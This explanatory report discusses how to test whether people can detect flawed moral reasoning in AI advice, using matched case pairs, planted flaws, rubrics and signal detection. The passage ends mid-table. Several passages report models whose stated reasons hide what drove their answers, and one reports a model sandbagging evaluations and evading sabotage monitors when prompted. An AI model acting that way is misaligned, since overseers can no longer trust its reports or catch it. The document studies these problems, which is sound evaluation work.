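The simplest control is to give every author the same word limit, say 150 to 200 words, before they write. Cutting the longer answer afterwards is riskier because the cut may remove the one consideration that mattered. But chatbots often write more when they have no limit, so a test with a limit no longer reflects the advice people receive, and the limit may remove a real advantage of the chatbots' answers.

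It isn't clear how large that advantage is. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compared 13 models and found no significant correlation between response length and the sophistication of their moral reasoning, which other language models scored on a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. But with 13 data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

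Even when answers are the same length, their style can reveal whether a human or a machine wrote them. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) identifies systematic differences in grammar and rhetoric between human and machine text, and these persist in larger models. Designers can reduce these clues by having one editor, human or machine, rewrite all the answers, including the human ones, with the same level of formality and the same kind of vocabulary. If only the machine answers are edited, the editing itself will reveal which ones they are.

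Garcia and colleagues tried something similar but edited only the AI's justifications. They had a GPT-3.5 model shorten davinci-002's justifications to under 120 characters, imitate human examples and add occasional typos. It added too many, and the researchers had to correct about a fifth of them. Participants became worse at spotting the AI but still did better than chance. They also still treated typos as a sign of a human author, even though typos were now equally common in the human and AI justifications.

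In personal dilemmas, participants showed no preference between these rewritten answers and the human ones. Garcia and colleagues think this probably shows that linguistic quality affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. The result is weak support for that view, because davinci-002 had no significant advantage in personal dilemmas before the rewriting either. Also, 120 characters is about twenty words, which may leave no room for a second reason, so any loss of support could just as easily be due to missing reasons as to less polished language.

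Rewriting can also change the reasoning under test. In the care case, one answer defends the 84-year-old woman's right to decide and then concludes that she must move. An editor smoothing the prose might add "but her safety has to come first", which supplies the missing step and removes the flaw. Editing can also introduce a flaw. An answer might recommend residential care only if doctors can't treat the cause of her falls, and an editor might cut that condition to save space.

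Automatic checks won't reliably catch such changes. Nature Asia reports that Sourati and colleagues had three language models rewrite thousands of human texts. This reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50%, which is what a test designer wants. Of the rewritten texts, 87% scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. At that rate, about five answers in a set of 40 would fall below the threshold. An answer can also score high even though its meaning has changed, since deleting one "unless" leaves nearly all of a paragraph's content in place.

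As a safer check, two people who don't know the source can list each answer's premises and verdict before and after rewriting, and discard or repair any answer whose lists differ. If each spends ten minutes per answer, 40 answers would take about 13 hours between them.

### Showing the argument without the prose

Those lists have a second use. After raters have judged the full answer, the designers can show them the bare argument beside it and ask them to judge again:

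- A clear-headed adult should decide where she lives unless she endangers others.
- This woman is clear-headed and endangers nobody.
- Verdict: she should move to residential care against her will.

A gap in the reasoning just before the verdict is much easier to see in a list than in three sympathetic paragraphs. If many raters accept the prose and then reject the list, the prose probably kept them from noticing the gap. Some will change their minds only because being asked again makes them think they missed something, so a separate group should see the list from the start.

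None of the studies above used such a display, and it has drawbacks. Whoever writes the list must decide which unstated premises the author intended, and a generous reading can repair a bad argument. The list also makes errors easier to notice than they will be for the woman's son, who gets only the prose. And it removes tone, which sometimes affects how good the advice is, since a cold reply to a grieving person can be a bad one even if every premise is true. It therefore makes sense to collect ratings of the original answers as well.

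### Hiding the source and checking that it stayed hidden

Blinding takes little effort, but raters can still suspect who wrote an answer after the label is removed. Designers should therefore ask them, and Myers and Everett's procedure is a good model. They collected the ratings first, then told raters that an AI may be involved, and then asked them to guess. Asking after every answer, as Garcia and colleagues did, makes raters look for signs of AI throughout the task. But raters forget the answers if the question comes later, so they need to see them again when they guess.

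If an AI wrote half of the answers and raters identify the author correctly 50% of the time, the blinding may have worked, although a rater who always says "AI" will get the same score. If they are correct 70% of the time, the blinding failed, and their beliefs about the author may have affected their ratings. Comparing the ratings of people who guessed differently won't show how large that effect was, because a rater's low opinion of an answer may have led them to guess "AI".

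Designers can measure the effect by adding random labels to some copies of the same answers. This requires misleading some raters and telling them so afterwards, and it needs a large sample. An 80% chance of detecting the seven-point shift that Meincke and colleagues found would require about 800 independent choices under each label.

All of these controls affect only what evaluators read, so none of them would reveal the role of cost in the council adviser's recommendations.

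## When a good justification accompanies skewed priorities

The council's adviser cites only safety but bases its verdicts on cost. Yet an adviser that really put safety first could have given the son the same answer about his mother.

### Two weightings, one recommendation

Suppose an adviser scores both options from 0 to 10 on three considerations.

| Option | Safety | Her wishes | Cost saved |
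|---|---|---|---|
| Move to residential care | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Stay at home with visits | 4 | 9 | 3 |

The adviser multiplies each score by the weight it gives that consideration, adds up the results and recommends the option with the higher total. An adviser that puts safety first might give safety a weight of 0.6, her wishes 0.3 and cost 0.1. Moving then scores 6.8 (0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) and staying scores 5.4. If another adviser puts cost first, with weights of 0.2 for safety, 0.2 for her wishes and 0.6 for cost, moving scores 7.0 and staying scores 4.4. Both advisers recommend moving, and both can truthfully say that a home with night staff is safer for someone who keeps falling.

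The recommendation rules out few weightings. Moving leads by five points on both safety and cost, so the split of weight between those two doesn't affect the result. Moving trails by seven points on her wishes. If the weights add up to 1 and her wishes have weight w, moving wins by 5(1 − w) − 7w, which is positive whenever w is below 5/12. An auditor who saw only this recommendation could infer that her wishes got less than about 42% of the weight, but not how the adviser divided the rest between safety and cost.

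Now suppose home visits become the cheaper option, so the two cost scores swap, but nothing about the woman changes.

| Adviser | Original prices: move / stay | Swapped prices: move / stay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-led (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 6.8 / 5.4 | 6.3 / 5.9 |
| Cost-led (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 7.0 / 4.4 | 4.0 / 7.4 |

The safety-led adviser still recommends moving, but the cost-led one now recommends staying. Two cases that differ only in one feature, here the price, form a matched pair. Comparing the answers can reveal a priority that neither answer reveals alone.

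A switch within one pair shows that price affected that choice, but not how much weight the adviser gives price in general. An adviser with weights of 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05 would also switch, from moving (6.15, against 5.95 for staying) to staying (6.2, against 5.9 for moving). It gives cost little weight, but the choice is so close that a small saving settles it, and many people would accept cost as a tie-breaker. The safety-led adviser gives cost twice as much weight and doesn't switch.

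Cost can also affect the scores while the weights stay as stated. Suppose the safety-led adviser rates the woman's home as slightly safer whenever visits are cheaper, giving it 5 for safety instead of 4. At the swapped prices, staying now wins by 6.5 to 6.3. If the son asked for the weights, the adviser could report them accurately, because the skew would be in its estimate of how dangerous the house is. A reasonable reader might accept either safety score.

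Language models don't necessarily calculate weighted sums, and the arithmetic shows only that the same true, relevant reason can accompany very different priorities. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models have such gaps.

### Reasons that do not fit the choice

Sometimes it is easy to see that a model's justification doesn't match its choice. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. One model Takemoto tested, Google's PaLM 2, tended to spare less fit people over athletes. When he asked for its reasons, it often replied that fewer people would die, although the two groups were the same size. It gave the same reason when it had chosen to save the smaller group.

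Anyone can catch this error by counting the pedestrians, but the count won't show what drove the choice. The model is also long out of date, and Takemoto doesn't report how often it made this error.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* covers much newer models and uses the Kohlberg scale, which has six stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, from other people's expectations and society's rules at Stages 3 and 4, and from abstract principles at Stages 5 and 6. The stages describe reasons, so people at different stages can reach the same verdict. One person might refuse to move the woman against her will for fear of being sued (Stage 1), another because the law forbids it (Stage 4), and another because everyone has a right to direct her own life (Stage 6).

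The researchers put six dilemmas to the 13 models and collected more than 600 responses. They classified 86% of these as Stage 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20% in their human baseline. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. When a model's choices did not match its justifications, it gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. They call this mismatch "moral decoupling", and it was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. They attribute it to training, which they say has taught models the language of mature moral judgment without the reasoning it normally expresses.

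There are two reasons to be cautious about that inference. First, language models did the scoring. The three judges' average scores differed by only 0.12 of a stage, but all three had been through training that rewards talk of rights and dignity, so they may all overrate it. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend checking the scores against human ones. Second, they acknowledge that their interpretation may be circular, because Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what developers train models to write.

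Another weakness is that the dilemmas are well known. They include the trolley problem and Kohlberg's own Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Textbooks have discussed both for decades, so a model could reproduce a high-stage answer from its training data. Such an answer would be weak evidence of how the model handles a long, untidy message from a worried son.

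The most relevant finding here is the mismatch between the models' reasons and choices, which depends on assigning stages to actions as well as reasons. One of the paper's plots treats breaking a rule as the principled choice. By that standard, a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy has acted at a low stage for a high-stage reason, though the reason and the action are consistent. Nearly all the models followed the rule in the dilemma about a doctor and the truth, so some of the apparent mismatch may come from how the researchers classified actions. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (Cramér's V = 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1).

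Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how far each model's mix of stages differed from the human one. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76, while another gives every model a value above 0.60. The main table puts 10% of responses at Stage 4, but in the breakdown by model, only two of the 13 models produced any, at about 11% each, which would be under 2% overall. Given these conflicts, the 86% figure is best treated as "most".

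The researchers say that their evidence is correlational and can't prove that training caused the pattern. Even so, if nearly every model writes in terms of rights and universal principles whatever the dilemma, evaluators can't use that language to tell a well-reasoned answer from a badly reasoned one.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were always faithful, meaning that it reflected what produced the answer, an evaluator could check it for any mention of the council's costs.

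There is good evidence that a model's stated reasoning isn't always faithful. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that chains of thought can systematically misrepresent the causes of a model's predictions. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

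*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) introduces the term "unverbalized biases" for factors that systematically influence a model's decisions but that the model never cites as justification in its chain of thought. For example, a model that screens job applicants might be swayed by subtle clues to their demographic group without citing it as a reason. This is similar to a hidden moral priority, though a moral priority can also appear in the chain of thought and be missing only from the final answer. The paper also presents an automated method for finding such factors without access to a model's inner workings.

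The reasons a model gives can also depend on when it gives them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models more than 600 variations on the trolley problem. The models' chains of thought tended to favour duties, such as an obligation not to kill, but their explanations afterwards shifted notably towards consequences, such as the number of lives saved.

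Both accounts could be partly true, since a verdict can depend on both duties and consequences. But if the emphasis changes with the timing, neither account reliably shows how much weight the model gives to each. An evaluator who read only the chains of thought would form a different view of the model's priorities from one who read only the later explanations.

Newer models may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

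These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company also reports that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The overview doesn't discuss moral advice, so it provides no direct evidence that Astra conceals what drives its answers to people with a family problem. But it is evidence against the hope that chains of thought will reveal more as models improve, and OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. The company concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

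### Advice that changes with the question

The alternative is to compare verdicts across cases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They first gave 22 realistic dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

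The models were more altruistic than people in the conflicts with self-interest. In the moral dilemmas, they showed the omission bias mentioned earlier and usually endorsed inaction. The bias appeared again in two preregistered experiments, with 474 and 491 participants. The second experiment used everyday problems adapted from Reddit posts.

The altruism may have been partly a preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. A researcher who tested only questions where altruism required no action would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly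 selfless.

The models' yes–no bias was mostly a tendency to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in context. Cheung and colleagues measured it by asking about an act and then about its reverse. The bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

In the care case, this could leave a family with contradictory advice. The son asks whether his mother should move into residential care, and the adviser says no, because a clear-headed adult should decide where she lives. His sister asks whether their mother should stay at home, and the adviser says no, because she has fallen twice and nobody is there at night. Evaluators would probably rate either answer well on its own.

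An adviser with only an omission bias would pass that check, because it would tell both of them that their mother should stay where she is. To detect the bias, testers would have to change the starting point, for example by saying that she has already spent a trial month in the residential home, so doing nothing means staying there. If the advice changes, the adviser may favour inaction, although the change could also be legitimate because a frail person may need to avoid another upheaval.

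Omission bias is not obviously a flaw. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which cognitive biases a model should have is an ethical decision, and that one intuitive criterion is how well a bias works in practice. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and an adviser that knows little about a family might reasonably hesitate to recommend drastic changes. If the adviser says it leans towards inaction, someone who disagrees can discount its advice. Nobody could defend the yes–no bias in this way, because the son and his sister are asking the same question.

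A fourth study looked for the source of the biases. PsyPost reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning (further training after the initial training on text) and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that the chatbot training introduced the biases in Llama 3.1, though it is weaker evidence about GPT-4o or Claude because the study compared versions of only one model family.

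Maier told PsyPost that people's judgments of individual responses, which developers commonly use to train models, are not enough to detect such biases, and that researchers need to test systematically for inconsistent answers. This also applies to rating studies, since a rater who sees only the son's conversation cannot know what the adviser told his sister. The models date from 2024, but research on the problem continues, and *OMIT the Action* (2026) examines omission bias in models from several companies and ways to reduce it.

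### When the test creates the priority

Comparing verdicts can also mislead, because a badly designed test can make a model appear to have a priority that it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg (2025) showed this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* by repeating part of Takemoto's experiment. Takemoto had made models choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" and inferred their priorities from whom they spared. Oh and Demberg used the same method with Llama 2, a small model that Takemoto had also tested, and got nearly the same results, including apparent preferences for larger groups, men, older people and people of high status.

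When the researchers then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. A real preference for saving more lives wouldn't depend on how the options were labeled.

This happened because of how Takemoto's program had generated the scenarios. In those that compared groups of different sizes, choosing Case 1 favoured the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller one 2,086 times. There were similar imbalances in sex, age and status. The researchers would therefore have recorded two moral preferences for a model that always replied "Case 1" without considering the people involved, because it would have favoured the larger group in 75% of the scenarios that compared group sizes and men in about 75% of those that compared the sexes.

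Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each feature appeared equally often under each label, and tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt. Some versions only changed the punctuation between sections or turned an instruction into a question. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of scenarios. It could still do the task, since when one option killed people and the other spared them, it chose to spare them about 99% of the time with the original type of label.

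Some of the model's preferences were more stable than others. For scenarios that differed in only one respect, Oh and Demberg compared its answers to the original prompt and two altered versions, and counted a flip unless all three answers were the same. If each answer were a coin toss, 75% of scenarios would count as flips.

| What differed between the groups | Llama 3.1 70B: average share of scenarios that flipped |
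|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of people | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Age | 59% |
| Physical fitness | 59% |
| Sex | 70% |

The model did little better than a coin flip on comparisons by sex. Its preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives mostly held after the changes, so it would be wrong to dismiss every measured priority as an artefact.

Oh and Demberg probably overstate how much the wording mattered, because they used a setting that adds some randomness to a model's answers. Some of the flips could have happened if they had asked the same question twice. They also conclude that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas, which is hard to establish when the instructions allowed only one-word replies. The models were small or are now old, and GPT-4 was in the rebuilt experiment but not in the wording tests.

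*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* also measures priorities in this way, charting nine preferences for many models, including members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Oh and Demberg's results suggest treating any such preference as provisional until it has survived changes of label and order. Making those changes can conflict with other aims, such as comparing models directly with people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* kept the exact wording and answer format that people had seen to make that comparison direct, and explored the models' possible biases in supplementary work.

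The same mistake would be easy to make with the council's adviser. Suppose an auditor always lists the cheaper of residential care and home visits as option A. An adviser that prefers option A would recommend the cheaper option every time, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that cost was deciding its advice. To rule this out, the auditor needs to put the cheaper option second in half the cases and repeat some questions unchanged. If the adviser still recommends the cheaper option, the label and position can't be the explanation.

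## Writing test answers with known flaws

To find out whether raters notice bad moral reasoning, researchers need answers with known flaws. The most reliable way to write them is to take a sound answer and introduce one flaw, keeping the length and tone the same. If enough raters then judge the two versions differently, the flaw is almost certainly the reason.

The closest existing material comes from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios for testing language models. For 30 of these, six experts in moral philosophy wrote weak, middling and strong arguments of about 500 words each. Their instructions were to reason like an average middle-school pupil in the weak arguments, a college student in the middling ones and a trained philosopher in the strong ones. The weak arguments were supposed to ignore important considerations, reach a quick decision,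 miss affected people and show little nuance. A reader who prefers the strong argument could be reacting to any of these differences, or just to its more adult vocabulary. The arguments were useful for their original purpose, checking a scoring system, but researchers can't use them to find out which errors readers notice.

### The care case in four versions

Here is a clean answer to the son who asked about his 84-year-old mother:

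> I would recommend residential care. Your mother has fallen twice in a year, and nobody is with her at night, when a fall could leave her on the floor for hours. A residential home has night staff. This is a hard choice. She wants to stay in her own house, and because her mind is clear, that wish carries great weight. I think the risk outweighs it, but the decision is hers. I would ask her doctor why she fell before anyone decides, because a treatable cause could change my advice.

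The answer counts as clean even though many people would reject its recommendation, because it gets the facts right, mentions her wish, is open about the weighing and leaves the choice to her. The three flawed versions below recommend the same thing to the son, so a rater's opinion of residential care can't explain any difference in how they score them.

| Version | What changes | What a reader needs in order to notice |
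|---|---|---|
| Absurd reason | "This is a hard choice for any family" becomes "It also has a much luckier street number" | The answer |
| Omitted wish | The two sentences about her wish and her decision become "If she fell just after going to bed, she could be lying there until morning before anyone came. That is a very frightening thought for the whole family" | The answer and the son's message |
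| Skewed weighting | Nothing in this answer. In a companion case with identical facts, except that home visits are cheaper, the adviser recommends home visits and says that the mother's wish outweighs the risk | Both answers and the prices in both cases |

All versions of the son's answer are 90 words long. The sentence about a hard choice gives the absurd reason something harmless to replace. Replacing the point about night staff instead would have removed a good reason as well as adding a bad one. The second version has to drop both sentences, because keeping "the decision is hers" would bring her wishes back in. The replacement says more about a danger the answer has already mentioned, since a new reason, such as company at mealtimes, would be a second change. This makes the answer a little more alarming, which is hard to avoid when the length has to stay the same.

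An absurd reason is easy to spot, so including one shows whether raters are reading at all. The skewed weighting is the hardest flaw to spot, because a reasonable adviser could have written either answer in the matched pair.

### Checking the flawed and clean versions

At least two people who did not write the answers should check them. Each should first read only one version of a case and list its errors, because someone who sees both versions side by side can find the edit without judging the reasoning. The checkers can then compare the versions to confirm that nothing else changed. If none of them listed the planted flaw, the designers should point it out and ask the checkers whether they agree it is an error. Agreement confirms that the flaw is real but subtle. If a checker still sees no problem, the test item is bad.

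Confirming that a clean answer is clean is harder, because checkers have to establish that it has no flaws. Suppose a fifth of supposedly clean drafts contain an accidental flaw, each checker catches 70% of these, and the designers discard any draft with a reported flaw. With one checker, about 7% of the surviving drafts are still flawed. With two, about 2% are, if the checkers' misses are independent. People with similar training often miss the same flaws, so the real figure will probably be higher. GPT-4's reply to the man with the secret trust fund could easily have passed as a clean answer, and a careful rater who objected to its claim about the safety net would then have been marked wrong.

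### Flaws that do not require a moral theory

Designers can confirm some flaws without settling deep moral questions. They can check whether a factual premise matches the records and whether a verdict follows from its stated reasons, even if they don't endorse those reasons. Different advice on identical cases needs an explanation whatever one's moral views.

An omitted wish or stakeholder is slightly different, because calling it a flaw assumes that the person matters. This assumption is rarely controversial. A utilitarian would count the woman's wish because moving her against it could make her miserable, and a follower of Kant would count it because the choice is hers to make. They might disagree about how much weight to give her wish but agree that an answer can't leave it out. Chiu and colleagues had experts write marking criteria under five moral theories for a separate set of 150 scenarios.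 Test designers could treat an omission as an uncontested flaw only if it would be an error under all five theories.

### When the right answer is contested

Suppose the designers want to plant the flaw of giving safety too much weight. Experts may disagree about how much is too much, and *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) explains why such disagreements are hard to settle. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it. Moral experts have no equivalent test, and they disagree about particular cases, general principles and even what morality is. It is also unclear how to identify the real experts. An early system called MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts, but it needed a definite verdict for every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A test with one correct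 answer per item cannot accommodate such disagreement either.

Asking more people doesn't solve this. Condorcet proved that a majority is more likely to be right than its individual members if each, judging independently, is right more than half the time. A crowd can therefore label photographs accurately, and clearer photographs of the same people can confirm the labels. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowds are not similarly useful for controversial moral decisions. Nobody can check whether the voters meet Condorcet's condition without already knowing the right answers.

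They conclude that someone who reasonably disagrees with a controversial verdict has reason to accept it only if there are good grounds to think it is morally correct, as with a surgeon's advice, or if it comes from a fair procedure, as with an election result. They are writing about AI systems that affect whole societies, where much more is at stake than in a test's answer key. But their argument also applies to a rater who is marked wrong for caring more about safety than the people who wrote the key do. That rater can fairly ask why the key writers' opinion should count as the truth.

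Designers could therefore use only uncontested flaws. Their scores would be the easiest to defend, and the test could still include many flaws, such as the council adviser's hiding the cost. But a high score would be little evidence of how raters handle questions that divide people, which are often the reason someone asked for advice.

They could also score answers against a stated policy. For example, the council might adopt a rule that cost may affect a recommendation only if the answer says so. Raters can judge whether an answer follows the rule without endorsing the rule. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested a similar skill by asking twelve models to reason from a given moral principle to a verdict. The models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that the output format and the framing of the task caused much of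 this. Human raters may do poorly for the same reasons, so designers should test the instructions first.

A policy makes scoring possible by setting some disagreements aside. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of texts published by the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral views into a portable principle or score, and notes that this also determines what form disagreement can take. If the council's policy required always choosing the cheaper option, an answer that respected the woman's wish at extra cost would count as flawed. The policy therefore needs its own justification, and the score should be reported as compliance with that policy.

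Researchers can also record disagreement without marking anyone wrong. If 11 of 20 raters think an answer gives safety too much weight and nine do not, researchers report that split as the result. Recording splits across many cases can also reveal the adviser's leanings. For example, raters might divide about evenly on each of 40 care cases, while the adviser recommends residential care in 38 of them. None of those 38 answers may be a mistake, but families should know that the adviser strongly favors residential care.

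The best compromise is probably to score only the uncontested flaws and report the contested cases separately. A combined score would reflect both evaluators' skill and their agreement with the designers.

### Rubrics as answer keys

A rubric is a list of criteria that describe the considerations a good answer should contain and the errors it should avoid. For *MoReBench*, 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria, an average of 23 per scenario. Each criterion had to cover a single point and have a yes-or-no answer. The experts gave each one a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for an error serious enough to make the response harmful or invalidate its reasoning. A second expert reviewed each rubric and was told to remove criteria based on claims that many moral philosophers reject.

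Rubrics help check planted flaws because they turn a vague question about quality into several specific ones. Here is a shortened rubric for the care case. An answer's score is the share of the total weight it earns, and it earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the error.

| Criterion | Weight | Clean | Absurd reason | Omitted wish | Skewed weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the danger of a fall when she is alone | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
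| Mentions her wish to stay at home | +3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says the decision is hers | +2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks why she fell | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a clear recommendation | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relies on an irrelevant reason | −2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Score | | 100% | 86% | 64% | 100% |

The rubric separates the clean answer from the first two flawed ones, but it gives the cost-driven adviser full marks. Adding criteria would not help, because the son's answer is word for word the same as the clean one.

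An answer with a serious error can also get a high total score. The paper's sample rubric concerns a Himalayan expedition whose strongest climber, Alex, shows signs of altitude sickness. The absolute values of its weights add up to 51, and recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague has a weight of −3. An answer that made that recommendation but satisfied all the other criteria would still score 48 out of 51, or 94%. For flaw detection, the criterion that the planted flaw violates matters far more than the total.

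A low total isn't good evidence of an error either. When another five experts wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions in the 30 test scenarios, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The similar averages suggest that the rubrics don't favour one conclusion, although 30 scenarios could easily fail to reveal a gap of several points. But philosophers trying to write good answers still earned little more than half the maximum. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the rubrics are useful for separating bad reasoning from good but less reliable for separating medium quality from high.

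Designers could use the results for AI models to find realistic flaws. On average, the models' written reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about integrating the considerations logically (the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table). In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients. Planting an omission like this tests raters more fairly than planting one that no current system would make.

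### Whether more considerations mean better reasoning

In a reply to *MoReBench*, Zhu and Lazar argue that its human-written rubrics make models look worse than they are. They had eleven models write their own rubrics and, across 100 scenarios, counted 5,748 points that were only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that were only in the human one, a ratio of 2.26. They call this ratio a minimum because they chose the scenarios where the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique points.

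These totals add up eleven comparisons with the same human rubrics. In a typical comparison, about five points per scenario appeared only in the model's list and about two only in the philosopher's. Some of the difference comes from longer lists. In another sample of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per scenario and the philosophers about 23, and GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio, 4.44. GPT-5.4 also helped to decide which points were unique, which may have favoured its own lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists were about as long as the philosophers', and its ratio was 1.63. So the models did find more, but by a smaller margin than the headline figure suggests.

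Nearly half of the points found only in the models' rubrics concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting actionable steps or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences, harm and benefit (917 against 878), while the models had more about duties, rights and autonomy (397 against 237). In a dilemma about whether a journalist should celebrate a band whose singer faces misconduct allegations, GPT-5.4 sensibly added that the journalist's lifelong love of the band might bias him, and that he could consult an editor. But it missed the philosopher's point that the other band members might be blameless. That point is more useful than the suggestion about the editor to someone trying to detect an omitted stakeholder.

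A longer list is therefore not necessarily a better analysis. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that moral reasoning means organising relevant considerations coherently, not listing as many as possible. They add that rubrics of this kind don't test for fallacies or for whether the recommendation fits the argument. A long answer can also hide an irrelevant point among good ones, and Kilov and colleagues found that several models were poor at telling them apart. Chiu and colleagues tried to offset the advantage of longer answers by scaling scores to a standard length of 1,000 characters, but the correction is crude. A model that averaged 2,000 characters and satisfied every criterion would score 50, below one that averaged 1,000 characters and satisfied 60%.

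Zhu and Lazar's other main criticism is that many human criteria are too narrow. The instructions required criteria that most good responses would meet, so Zhu and Lazar had language models identify and rewrite the 44% of criteria that failed this standard. The average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. One original criterion, in a case about refusing medication, required the answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version only requires it to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation, which is fairer to a good answer that reasons differently.

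Broad criteria are less useful for catching flaws, though. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost as high as the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 90.2. In the care case, a criterion such as "considers the mother's interests" would pass the answer that never mentions her wish, because her safety is also one of her interests. A rubric for planted flaws should therefore describe a good answer in general terms but name the exact point the designers removed.

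### Planting a priority in a set of answers

If evaluators can't find a flaw by applying a rubric to any single answer, they need different test material, because a single answer is evidence only of moral performance. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators also need evidence of moral competence to predict a model's future behaviour and to decide how much the public should trust it. UAB, where co-author Joshua May works, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that requires such evidence.

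To test whether raters can detect a priority like the council adviser's, designers can write a secret rule and apply it to a set of cases. They might describe six frail people, write two versions of each case with different prices, and always recommend the cheaper option while citing only safety or the person's wishes. Because they wrote the rule, they know what determines the recommendations. An adviser choosing at random would pick the cheaper option in all twelve cases only about once in 4,000 sets.

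The comparison set needs the same twelve cases with advice that ignores price. For example, the advice could recommend residential care for three of the people and home visits for the other three at both sets of prices. Each set of answers then contains six recommendations of each kind, so raters can't identify the flawed set by counting and have to compare the recommendations with the prices.

Real priorities are rarely this absolute. An adviser might use cost to decide only close cases, so designers should also write a set of answers in which price changes the advice for just two of the six people. Raters who catch the strict rule but miss the weaker one would probably miss a real adviser that used cost only as a tie-breaker.

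## Measuring how well people detect the flaws

Once researchers have a set of flawed and clean answers, they can score a rater much as they would score a medical test. The rater reads each answer and says whether it contains a moral reasoning error. Her hit rate, H, is the share of flawed answers that she flags, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean answers that she flags. Researchers need both rates because a rater who flags every answer has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing flawed answers from clean ones.

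Signal detection theory, a statistical model, turns these rates into two measures that are more useful. It assumes that every answer arouses some suspicion in the rater, that flawed answers arouse more on average, and that she flags an answer when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well she separates flawed answers from clean ones. Response bias, written c, measures how readily she flags answers, whether or not they are flawed.

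d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation higher, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A rater who flags flawed and clean answers equally often has a d′ of 0. Her c is positive if she is reluctant to flag answers and negative if she flags them freely.

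### Two raters with the same accuracy

Suppose two raters each judge 40 flawed and 40 clean answers. Rater B is suspicious of AI and flags far more of them.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
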